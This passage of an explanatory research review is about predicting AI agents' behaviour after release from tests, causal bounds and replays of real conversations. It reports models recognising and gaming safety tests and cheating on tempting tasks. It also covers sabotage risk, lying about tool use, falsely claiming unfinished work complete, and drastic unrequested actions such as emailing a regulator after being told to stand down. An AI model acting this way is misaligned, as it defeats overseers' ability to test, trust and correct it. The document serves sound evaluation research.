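Real agents are not perfectly grounded and may not maximise anything exactly. The paper shows how the bounds change in four cases, using the patients who take the second drug.

| Assumption | Smallest gap in favour of treatment 1 | Smallest gap in favour of treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
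| Exact grounding | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Beliefs within 0.1 of the true probabilities | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| Agent pursues a proxy that agrees with at least 90% of true recoveries | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Nothing known about the agent's goal | −1 | −1 |

For the second row, Bellot and colleagues drew random sets of beliefs near the true probabilities and kept the worst result, but a random search can miss the worst case. If an agent's beliefs about each treatment misplace a tenth of the probability in the least favourable way, the gaps are −0.6 and −0.9.

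The third row is for an agent that has learned its own idea of recovery, which is related to the measured one but not identical. Even if the agent counted every true recovery as a success, the first number would be −0.6 rather than −0.4, because it might also count some failures as successes. Developers can't observe this inner goal, so they have to justify the 90% in some other way.

An agent might also ignore differences in utility up to some threshold λ. The developer can then exclude a decision only if the smallest gap exceeds λ. In the example with 90% of sessions unapproved, the smallest gap in favour of backups is 0.315 − 0.1 = 0.215, so the exclusion still holds if λ is below 0.215.

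Partial knowledge of the agent's causal diagram, by contrast, narrows the range. Bellot and colleagues consider a recorded variable that accounts for all confounding between blood pressure and recovery, and prove that the bounds become strictly tighter. In the extreme case, the agent's world model has no confounding between the two. Observing blood pressure at level 1 is then equivalent to setting it there, so the agent expects recovery rates of 100% on treatment 1 and 50% on treatment 0, and will certainly choose treatment 1. But the assumption has to hold in the agent's world model, not just among the patients.

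### How much the bounds can tell a developer

The bounds cover every world model that fits the data, however strange. In model B, raising the blood pressure of a type 2 patient makes treatment 1 stop working and treatment 0 start working. An AI trained on real patients might be very unlikely to learn anything like this, but the bounds don't account for how likely each model is. A decision that the developer can't exclude is therefore consistent with the data, but may still be unlikely.

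Bellot and colleagues contrast their approach with that of Yoshua Bengio and others, who use the data to assign each theory a probability and then derive a probability of harm. This can produce useful forecasts when worst-case analysis cannot rule anything out, but the forecasts depend on the probability assigned to each theory before seeing the data.

The opposite error, excluding a decision that the agent could take, is more dangerous. It can happen when an agent doesn't maximise the recorded utility, because the bounds cover the worst case across world models but not across kinds of agent. Bellot and colleagues give the example of an AI trained never to pick a harmful action, whatever its expected utility. It is also unclear what a general-purpose chatbot would be maximising. Bellot and colleagues tested none of this on a real AI system, and all their figures come from the five types of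 patient.

The theorems also assume unlimited data and no feedback loops, so they do not cover conversations in which each response affects the next message. They do not use the agent's statements about itself either. A developer could ask a language model what it would do if the environment changed, but Bellot and colleagues point out that the model's answer may not match its behaviour.

Since developers can often copy a customer's set-up into the test, the theorems matter most for deployments that nobody can reproduce in advance.

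### What an agent must know to adapt well

An earlier result by two of the same researchers seems more encouraging. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that any agent with low regret under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. Regret is the utility an agent loses compared with the best possible policy. The lower the regret, the more accurate the model must be.

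Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't experiment on the patients. To make consistently good decisions there and after other such changes, the doctor must know how treatments affect diseases and how diseases cause symptoms.

The proof recovers the agent's world model from the points at which its decisions switch. Suppose the medical AI learns that a randomly chosen fraction q of patients will take the second drug, but not which ones. Without the drug, treatment 1 has an advantage of 0.2. Under model B, it has a disadvantage of 0.4 among patients who take the drug, so its overall advantage is

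0.2 × (1 − q) − 0.4 × q

This reaches zero at q = 1/3. An AI with model B therefore switches to treatment 0 once more than a third of patients take the drug, while an AI with model A never switches. An observer who sees the switch at one third can calculate the −0.4. Richens and Everitt use many such mixtures to reconstruct the causal diagram and its probabilities for every variable that affects the utility.

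The two results are compatible because one concerns behaviour in a single environment, which reveals little about an agent's world model, and the other concerns good decisions under every change, which reveal almost all of it. If a developer knew that the medical AI adapts well to changes in blood pressure, the developer could use medical knowledge to predict the AI's choice, because the AI's model would have to agree with the facts. But the developer is still trying to find out whether the AI adapts well. Developers should therefore test responses to many separate changes, including changes that no customer has asked for.

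The 2024 theorem also has a narrow scope. It applies only to agents that make good decisions under changes to every variable in the environment, though Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer changes would reveal part of their causal knowledge. It does not cover agents whose decisions alter the environment on which their utility depends, such as a coding agent that edits files, although the researchers expect to be able to extend it. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a related theorem for agents that pursue many different goals, but it does not extend to agents that care only about the immediate outcome, because they do not need to learn how their actions change the world.

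### Looking inside the agent and at its training

Since models A and B behave the same in the test, a developer who can't run the right test needs other evidence, which could come from the agent's internal workings. Richens and Everitt describe a study in which researchers trained a language model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and found a representation of the board inside it. When the researchers edited this representation, the model's predictions changed to fit the new position, even for positions unlike any in its training.

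To apply the same method to the medical AI, a developer would find its representation of blood pressure, set it to level 1 and observe which treatment the AI recommends. This would intervene on the agent's beliefs rather than on a patient. But the Othello researchers knew what to look for because the game has a small board and known rules. The developer of a general language model might not know which variables matter or whether an edit changes only one of them.

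Another approach, developmental cognitive interpretability, tries to predict an agent's behaviour in new situations from how its goals and beliefs form during training. It assumes that a few interpretable quantities, such as how much the agent values each feature of an object, are enough to describe its behaviour, and that these quantities depend on the training in a regular way. If so, researchers could learn the pattern from agents they have already trained and apply it to new ones.

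*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) tested this on 298 small agents that learned to find coloured shapes in mazes. Some had one goal, such as a red cross, and others had two in succession. In training, an agent that seeks red things and one that seeks crosses look the same, since both go to the red cross. To tell them apart, Brown and Young put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

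The choices were fairly consistent. For 108 of the agents, Brown and Young scored each object using three-quarters of the pairs, and the scores predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and goals from the first stage of training often persisted after the second.

These scores describe an agent after someone has tested it. To predict the choices from the training alone, Brown and Young simulate how the value of each feature grows. In a simplified version, an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape, and training raises both equally until the goal object's value reaches 2:

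1. An agent that starts from zero and trains on a red cross ends with red = 1 and cross = 1.
2. It then trains on a black cross, which already has a value of 1 because of its shape. Training adds 0.5 to each of its features, which gives cross = 1.5 and black = 0.5.
3. Red still has a value of 1, so the agent prefers a red ring to a black one, although its most recent training was on a black object.

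The full method also allows for some features being easier to learn than others, and for training on one feature changing the value of another. It predicted choices better than the simpler alternatives Brown and Young tried, even when they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training and applied it to agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so the method may not yet capture the effects of order well.

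The experiment used one type of neural network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, and the researchers trained each agent only once. The method also learned from 190 different training histories. The developer of a large language model can't repeat the model's full training 190 times with variations, so the developer would have to learn the pattern from much smaller models and assume that the pattern holds for the large one.

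## Does recognising a test change what the model does?

Even if an evaluator copies a customer's tasks, tools and reviewers, the hypothetical coding agent may recognise that it is being tested. If it acts differently as a result, the test results will not accurately show how it behaves at work. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, whether or not the model mentions it.

In a causal diagram, recognition lies on a path from the test setting to behaviour:

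- signs of a test → recognition → unsafe action
- signs of a test → unsafe action
- recognition → remarks about being tested

The second line is there because a feature that gives a test away, such as a blatantly dangerous request, can also affect behaviour directly.

People often confuse three claims: that a model can tell tests from real use, that it says so, and that its behaviour changes as a result. To support the first, researchers need transcripts from both tests and real use, and the model has to sort them better than chance. *WARP*, by Li, Chew and colleagues, examined 4,608 runs of six models on four safety benchmarks for web-browsing agents. When asked, the models classed more than half of the runs on every benchmark as evaluations. To interpret that figure, we also need to know how often the same models mistake real browsing for a test. *Do models know when they are being evaluated?*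 tried 162 different questions because models' answers were so sensitive to wording.

Researchers can check whether a model says it is being tested more easily than whether it recognises the test, because they can search its answers and written reasoning for such remarks. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, treat the rate of these remarks as a lower bound on awareness. They treat a model's ability to distinguish test transcripts from deployment transcripts when asked as closer to an upper bound.

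Showing that recognising a test changes an agent's behaviour requires an intervention that changes recognition and nothing else. Comparing sessions where the agent voices suspicion with those where it doesn't is not enough. Suppose half of 1,000 test sessions contain a blatantly dangerous request and half a subtle one. The agent acts unsafely in 2% of the blatant sessions and 20% of the subtle ones, whether or not it suspects a test. It voices suspicion in 80% of the blatant sessions and 20% of the subtle ones. Unsafe actions then occur in 5.6% of the sessions where it voices suspicion and 16.4% of the others, so recognition seems to make the agent much safer even though it has no effect.

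If recognition does have an effect, its influence on a forecast is easy to calculate. Suppose the agent acts unsafely in 2% of the sessions it takes for tests and 10% of those it takes for real. Let r be the share of sessions it takes for tests. If nothing else differs between test and deployment,

rate in use − rate in test = (r_test − r_use) × (10% − 2%)

If r, the share of cases in which the agent suspects a test, is 60% in the test and 5% in deployment, the test rate is 5.2% and the deployment rate is 9.6%. This gap of 4.4 points would disappear if the agent behaved the same way whether or not it suspected a test, or if it suspected a test equally often in both settings.

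### Recognition from the task and from the environment

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, distinguishes two ways a model can recognise a test (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). It can recognise the test from the task, such as a suspiciously convenient chance to do harm, or from the environment, such as a tool that returns obviously fake results.

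Their tests built on Petri, an open-source program in which one AI model plays the users and the tools that another model deals with. They found that Petri's simulations were often unrealistic. To improve them, they studied the requests that Claude Code sends and reproduced its tools and instructions. They then compared three sets of sessions:

- real sessions in which the Institute's own staff used Claude Code;
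- simulated sessions with tasks summarised from those real ones;
- simulated sessions in which the model, working as a research assistant at an AI company, had an opportunity to sabotage safety research.

The first two sets contain similar tasks in different environments, so a model that can tell them apart is responding to the environment. Most models did worse than chance when picking the simulated session from a pair. The best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. The real sessions all came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, while each model judged simulated sessions it had generated itself, so a difference in style might explain part of that 62%.

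The sabotage sessions used the same improved environment, yet every model rated them as more test-like than real use, so the task itself revealed that they were tests. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* similarly found that, in open-weight models, awareness of being tested depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was.

Souly and colleagues point out that a forecast can still be accurate when the task itself makes the model suspect a test. If the deployed model receives the same tasks, it will suspect a test there too, so the recognition rates in testing and in use, r_test and r_use, will be equal. This argument doesn't apply to tasks that the model receives only in tests, and many of the most serious risks involve work that developers probably don't yet give to AI.

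Without reasoning, the pre-release Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7% of the Institute's scenarios, compared with 26.5% for Sonnet 4.5. With reasoning, the figures were 17.1% and 36.3%. The researchers found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested. They acknowledge that their tests could have missed a model that sabotages research only when it is highly confident of not being caught.

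*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) says that evaluation awareness has increased as models have become more capable. Anthropic's own investigations found that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 were the most aware of their situation among its recent models. *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (AIAIAI.FYI, December 2026) reported that the Institute had warned British policymakers that the monitoring of AI models is not keeping up with the models.

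### Making tests harder to recognise

Earlier work tried to make Petri's simulations more realistic by filtering out the simulator's least realistic actions. Ahlqvist and colleagues tried two other techniques. In the first, critique refinement, the simulator drafts four versions of each action. In each of two rounds, a copy of the model under test criticises each version and the simulator revises it. Another copy then picks the version that looks most like real use. The second technique places the model inside the software that real coding agents run in, such as Claude Code, so that its instructions and tools match deployment.

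The researchers measured success by showing the tested model one simulated transcript and one real one and asking which was more realistic. If it could not tell them apart, the simulation would win 50% of the time. These are the shares it won:

| Model under test | Ordinary simulation | With critique refinement | Ordinary coding simulation | Inside real agent software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
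| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

In coding tasks, the two techniques together did better than either alone for every model. Still, most models could nearly always pick out the simulation. This may be partly because the tasks differed. For critique refinement, the real transcripts came from WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, while the simulations tempted the model to misbehave. However, copies of the same model chose the drafts and judged the results, so some of the improvement may come from tailoring the simulations to that judge.

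The models also behaved differently in the more realistic simulations. Scores for concerning behaviour rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but fell for GPT-5.5. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that the scenarios had also become longer, more gradual and less blatant, so lower awareness may not explain these changes. GPT-5.5's worst behaviour in the ordinary simulations was drastic action that nobody had asked for. For example, it emailed a regulator when it had found evidence of wrongdoing, had been bluntly told to stand down and had no human to turn to. The realistic versions never created that situation. Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, often refused openly harmful requests in the ordinary versions but went along with harm hidden in routine work. The experiment shows that realism affects what a test finds, but it can't show how much of the change came from recognition.

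Making tests more realistic also takes computing time that could go towards a wider search. When the researchers used a similar amount of computing time on longer simulations with many branches, they found more concerning behaviour. But the most realistic branch for Sonnet 4.6 won only 18% of its comparisons, while critique refinement won 28% on the same scenarios. A developer who wants to discover what can go wrong might prefer the wider search, but one who fears that the model is gaming the test needs realism. Another option is to start with real conversations, which Williams and colleagues do partly to avoid evaluation awareness.

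### Telling a model that it is in a test

On 3 November 2026, OpenAI published *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study of agents that come across a warning, restriction or obstacle during long tasks and have to decide how to respond. The study compared six models' success rates in safety evaluations with their success rates on decisions in production (real use) that tested "a comparable distinction". It also intervened on what the model knew about the test.

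All six models did worse in the evaluations. This was unexpected, because the usual fear is that models behave better when they recognise a test. Hsu and Arnesen suggest that the effect of recognising a test depends on what the model thinks the test is for. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated an incorrect objective in their reasoning.

They then changed what the agents were told. Telling the agents that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Naming the correct objective raised the success rate substantially, and naming an incorrect one lowered it. SEIKOURI's *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent*, a commentary on the study, reports that GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded 92% of the time when told that the test was about respecting warnings, but 18% of the time when told that the same test was about resisting prompt injection.

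The comparison with production is reliable only to the extent that the cases match. Two decisions can depend on the same distinction and still differ in difficulty, and evaluators tend to write hard cases because easy ones reveal little. Suppose an agent obeys 95% of clear warnings and 60% of ambiguous ones. If 80% of the warnings in real use are clear but only 20% of those in the test are, it will obey 88% of warnings in use and 67% in the test. This 21-point gap would appear even if the agent never recognised the test. The link between large gaps and wrong guesses is evidence for Hsu and Arnesen's explanation, but it is based on six models, and those that misread tests may also differ from the others in other ways.

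The intervention is more convincing because the tests stayed the same. However, it is a fat-hand intervention, since the message changed more than awareness. Saying that the test is about respecting warnings also reminds the agent to respect them. The incorrect objective may have acted as bad advice, because a prompt injection is text planted in a file or web page to give an agent unauthorised orders, and an agent watching for one might mistake a genuine warning for a trick and ignore it. Both messages could have these effects on an agent that didn't know it was being tested. An evaluator could check this by giving the same hints as ordinary user advice, without mentioning an evaluation.

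The lack of a significant effect from the plain statement also does not prove that recognition is harmless. Telling an agent that it is being tested adds little if it already suspects this, and even a fairly large effect can fail to reach significance in a small sample.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports a different pattern from an informal experiment on two Anthropic models. peralice took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line saying that it belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The added line hints at the objective as well as announcing a test, so the result doesn't contradict Hsu and Arnesen. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

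Fable 5.2 also cheated in only about 10% of runs on a larger set of such temptations, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. But it cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had exploitable flaws, so its good record may partly reflect an ability to recognise when a task is designed to tempt it.

Recognition can also make behaviour worse. *Models may behave worse when eval aware* describes cases in which Google's Gemini took unethical actions after clearly reasoning that the scenario was simulated or fictional. A model may act less carefully if it concludes that nobody can be hurt. Because recognition can make behaviour either better or worse, a developer can't correct for it by adding a fixed safety margin to every test result.

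### Changing recognition inside the model

Researchers can change the model's internal activity instead of its prompt. One method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that breaks this activity into many "features", which often correspond to recognisable topics. Researchers can then suppress a feature while the model runs and see what changes.

In 2025, Anthropic suppressed features in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had grown stronger during training, including ones it described as "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety". According to Longterm Wiki, this reduced how often the model voiced awareness of being tested from 80% to between 0% and 40%, and increased misaligned behaviour from 0% to between 1% and 9%. In his 2025 talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, reported that removing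 awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced such behaviour.

These results suggest that the tests had made the models look safer than they were. But a feature's label is only a summary of the cases in which it tends to be active. The feature for suspicious content might also help a model notice fraud, and the one for AI safety might carry knowledge of why an action is dangerous. Suppressing either could make the model behave worse even if its recognition of tests had no effect:

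- Intended: suppression → recognition → misaligned behaviour
- Actual: the same path, plus suppression → wariness or knowledge of harm → misaligned behaviour

Researchers can look for this second path by suppressing unrelated features just as strongly, or by checking whether the altered model still detects fraud in ordinary work. They also need a measure of recognition other than the model's remarks, because a model that has stopped mentioning tests may still recognise them.

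In later work, *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* located activity related to test awareness in several open-source reasoning models and steered the models towards or away from it. This significantly affected their safety, but differently in different models. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separated Qwen3-32B's remarks about a test of its abilities from those about a test of its limits. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its remarks were about a test of its abilities than when they were about a test of its limits, whichever way the researchers steered it. The average effect of suppressing "awareness" as a single quantity therefore depends on how common each kind is. This agrees with OpenAI's finding that the supposed objective of a test matters more than whether the model recognises that it is being tested.

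Anthropic also examines its models' internal activity when it audits them. A judge linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of the transcripts from the Mythos 5.2 audit, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that this gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect. If awareness made the model safer in half of those transcripts and less safe in the other half, the overall rate of misbehaviour might hardly change.

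Training can also change whether a model recognises a test, with equally ambiguous results. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) gave OpenAI's o3 model alignment tests, which check whether a model pursues the intended goals, over the course of its training. The share of these tests in which o3 mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during a stage meant only to improve its abilities, although none of the tests was part of the training. They also tracked "metagaming", a broader habit of reasoning about how a task is graded or overseen.

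In a test that pressured the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% of runs at the end of that stage to 2.7% in the released model, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or to stop writing about the grader. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they are still working on a way to distinguish these explanations.

### Why some difference may always remain

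An evaluator who suspects that a model is dangerous has to keep the test safe, so the database is a copy, the money isn't real and the emails go nowhere. A useful deployment gives the model some power over the real world. Even if a test copies everything else faithfully, it differs in this respect from a real opportunity to do serious harm, and a sufficiently capable model could look for signs of the difference.

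A model could pass every test and still do harm in deployment without correctly classifying every session as one or the other. It could behave well by default and do harm only after seeing something that no test could contain, such as proof that a large payment had reached a real account. In Bellot and colleagues' theorem, p is the share of test cases with the relevant condition. Here p is zero, so the test results rule nothing out.

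The same problem makes recognition hard to measure. Researchers can check whether a model distinguishes a simulated test from a simulated deployment, but both are tests, and a capable model could treat both as tests. Real transcripts help, but those available before release come from earlier models or from low-stakes work. Souly and colleagues' near-chance result, for instance, concerned ordinary coding.

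The argument applies only to models that reason strategically about when to misbehave. According to a comment on *A framework for eval awareness*, eval awareness mostly doesn't matter if a model's strategic reasoning is poor, as it often is today. A coding agent that deletes a database because it misunderstood an instruction can make the same mistake when tested on a disposable copy.

Even for strategic models, recognising a test matters only if it changes behaviour. cheema uses the term "evaluation invariance" for behaving the same whether or not a model thinks it is being tested, and Anthropic asks for this in the document that sets out how Claude should behave. Evaluators can check for it by varying the signs that suggest a test and seeing whether behaviour changes. This would expose a model like Fable 5.2 in peralice's experiment. But every version they compare is still a test in which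 the model can't cause real harm, so a model that misbehaves only when it is certain it isn't being tested would pass.

Developers could also argue that a test only has to be one that the particular model can't recognise as a test. They would have to show this again for each new model. SEIKOURI reports OpenAI's observation that each generation of its models has shown more evaluation awareness than the last, so a new model may recognise a test that its predecessor did not.

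Another reply is that "deployment awareness" matters instead, meaning whether a model can be sure that it is not in a test. A model that behaves well because it always suspects a test would also behave well in deployment. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found some evidence on this in real use. Reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal coding conversations and about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. The model did not show that it knew it was deployed in any of the confirmed cases. This evidence covers only what models wrote down. A model could also act on a belief that nobody was monitoring it, whether or not it thought it was in a test.

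*Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) proposes exploiting this uncertainty by making deployment look more like a test. The strategy might restrain a model that is waiting for a safe moment to do harm. It could have the opposite effect on the models in Hsu and Arnesen's study, which did worse in tests, or on Gemini when it treats a scenario as fictional.

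## How well does replaying real conversations predict behaviour after release?

Developers can make a test harder to recognise by building it from real conversations. OpenAI's method, deployment simulation, removes the last answer from recorded conversations with a model already in use and has an unreleased model write a new one. Williams and colleagues tried it on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They compared the simulated rates of misbehaviour with the rates after release.

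### From a recorded conversation to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations. For each one it keeps the prefix, meaning the conversation up to and including that message, and discards the rest.
2. The candidate model, the one awaiting release, writes the next response in an environment that resembles the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
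4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list and freezes a grader for each category. A grader is a fixed set of instructions that another AI model follows to label responses. The share of responses it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders label real conversations with the new model, and the developer compares the two rates.

The graders stay the same, so a gap between forecast and outcome can't come from a changed definition of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories for GPT-5.4. Eleven covered disallowed content, such as help with violent crime, and nine mostly covered misaligned behaviour, such as claiming that an unfinished task was complete.

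The simulation intervenes on the model that writes the next response. It holds the history fixed, including earlier answers that the old model wrote. Williams and colleagues write X → Y when model X completes conversations recorded with model Y, so 5.4 → 5.2 means that GPT-5.4 answers GPT-5.2's users. With h for a prefix and c for a category of misbehaviour, the forecast and the outcome are:

forecast = Σ P_Y(h) × P_sim(c | h, X)

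outcome = Σ P_X(h) × P_real(c | h, X)

A behaviour occurs at the same rate in replay as after release if the new model's users bring it the same mix of conversations and the model behaves the same way in the simulated environment as in the real one. In a selection diagram, this means that no S node points to the prefixes or the response.

Replaying real conversations preserves the correlations between conditions that random assignment would remove. If the company behind the invented coding agent replayed its logs with a new version of the agent, most risky tasks would still come with approval, because users chose it. This makes replay suitable for forecasting the effect of changing the model. It would not show the effect of making approval compulsory, because the logs don't contain reviewers' responses to commands that the old agent never proposed.

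### What the forecasts got right and wrong

The easiest thing to forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts, made up of real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. That test covers nine of the categories, all of them disallowed content. Across three changes of model, the real rate in these categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so in 7.

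Three of the six cases that the difficult prompts missed concerned extremism. No model gave an unsafe answer on that topic in the test, so the results showed no direction of change. When smaller changes are included, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 20 of 27 cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 16.

A developer learns which rates really changed by 1.5 times only after release. Before then, it has only the changes the simulation predicts, which were less reliable. The table gives rates per 100,000 responses for some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts.

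| Category | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast got the direction right in four of the six categories where it differed most from GPT-5.2's real rate. It got the direction wrong for fabricated facts and for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low.

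Overall, the forecasts were much closer than that. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5 times, so if the real rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. Williams and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of forecast and real rates, over 60 pairs of category and release. But some categories are hundreds of times more common than others, so a forecaster could get a high correlation just by knowing which ones are common.

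The GPT-5.4 forecasts also tended to be too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error. Twelve of the 20 were too low and seven too high, and all five errors larger than twofold were underestimates.

A more demanding comparison is with the assumption that nothing changes, which predicts GPT-5.2's rates for GPT-5.4. To compare the two, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast p against the number K of flagged responses in a sample of N:

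score = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

A lower score is better because it means the forecast made the observed count less surprising. The simulation scored better than the "no change" forecast in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average, and the test for an overall advantage gave p = 0.66. Common behaviours have the most influence on this average. Excluding fabricated facts would have made the simulation's average better than that of "no change", while excluding lying about tools, which the simulation predicted well, would have made it much worse.

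Williams and colleagues point out that many rates hardly moved between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which makes "no change" a hard forecast to beat. The simulation was closer than "no change" in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. Splitting the categories this way favours the simulation, because "no change" is bound to be off by at least that factor in all 11. Still, a developer that assumes no change will get no warning from its forecast when a rate is about to change.

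### How blind the forecasts were

The GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 results are retrospective. Only 4 of the 13 large changes above come from GPT-5.4, the only release for which the researchers registered forecasts without knowing the outcome. The simulation predicted all 4 correctly, while the difficult prompts predicted 2 correctly.

Even for GPT-5.4, the researchers made the final forecasts after release. They registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release, and a new set on 20 April, after making the simulation more realistic. The team did not look at the outcomes until 21 April. They then found and corrected two mistakes. One had made the difficult prompts look worse than they were. The other had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which weakened the "no change" forecast.

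| Version of the forecasts | Against "no change" | Against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | Better in 11 of 20, p = 0.64 | Better in 7 of 9, p = 0.13 |
| 20 April, outcomes unseen | Better in 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | Better in 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
| After corrections, outcomes seen | Better in 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | Better in 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

Williams and colleagues say that the last result against difficult prompts should not count as confirmatory, even though its p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05. The simulation probably estimates rates better than difficult prompts do, but one release is too little evidence to show whether it also beats "no change".

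### Where the errors came from

The forecast for GPT-5.4 could fail because its users had different conversations from GPT-5.2's, or because the simulated environment differed from the product. To separate these causes, the researchers ran another simulation after release, 5.4 → 5.4, in which GPT-5.4 completed conversations from its own deployment. This allows three comparisons:

- **Environment error:** 5.4 → 5.4 against the real rate. The model and the conversations are the same, so only the environment differs.
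- **Prefix error:** 5.4 → 5.2 against 5.4 → 5.4. The model and the environment are the same, so only the conversations differ.
- **Full error:** 5.4 → 5.2 against the real rate.

Expressed as ratios, the first two errors multiply to give the third. Suppose that 5.4 → 5.2 gives a rate of 20, 5.4 → 5.4 gives 25 and the real rate is 50. The old conversations then account for a factor of 0.8 (20/25) and the environment for 0.5 (25/50), so the forecast is 0.4 times the real rate. The errors can also cancel. If the old conversations had doubled the rate instead, the forecast would have matched the real rate by coincidence.

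The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main fault was generating responses through different software from the real product's, which they have since fixed. This is encouraging because developers can repair a simulator but can't record future conversations. However, the comparison involves two similar models in the same product, and the prefix error could be much larger for a release that attracts new kinds of work.

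The real rate also changes during a deployment. For the typical category, it varied more from week to week within a single deployment than from one model to the next, partly because OpenAI changed the models' instructions during deployment. Using only the most recent conversations might therefore improve the forecasts.

### Whether the model can tell

Williams and colleagues measured recognition in three ways, using GPT-5.2 both to produce the responses and to judge them.

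| Share of cases | Real use | Simulation | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–27% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8–76% |

When asked to classify a conversation, the model relied largely on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions. Its false alarms in real use mostly involved people who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

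In this comparison, GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations. In a real forecast, the new model continues conversations in which another model wrote the earlier answers, and it might detect the difference in style. The figures therefore show that replaying removes the usual signs of a test, but they don't rule out a new model detecting something odd.

### Standing in for the tools

A chat response often depends only on the text of the conversation, but a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that depend on files, servers and other people's work. An unreleased model with access to live systems could do the damage that the developer wants to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used another AI model to simulate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent.

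The simulator could consult four sources:

- the original session, so that it could return the same result for the same command;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands;
- a database of past tool calls and their results;
- read-only versions of network services.

A judge model then saw one real and one simulated ending to each task and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulation 11.6% of the time without these sources and 49.5% with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

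When GPT-5.4 completed its own recorded tasks with simulated tools, it misbehaved about as often as it had in real use. This match matters more than the simulation's realistic appearance, because a simulation can look real and still leave out whatever triggers misbehaviour. The record of the original session probably helped, since it preserves events such as lost connections, and unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour. The record helps less when a new model takes a different route from the old one, and the most worrying actions may be ones the old model never tried.

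### What a replay leaves out

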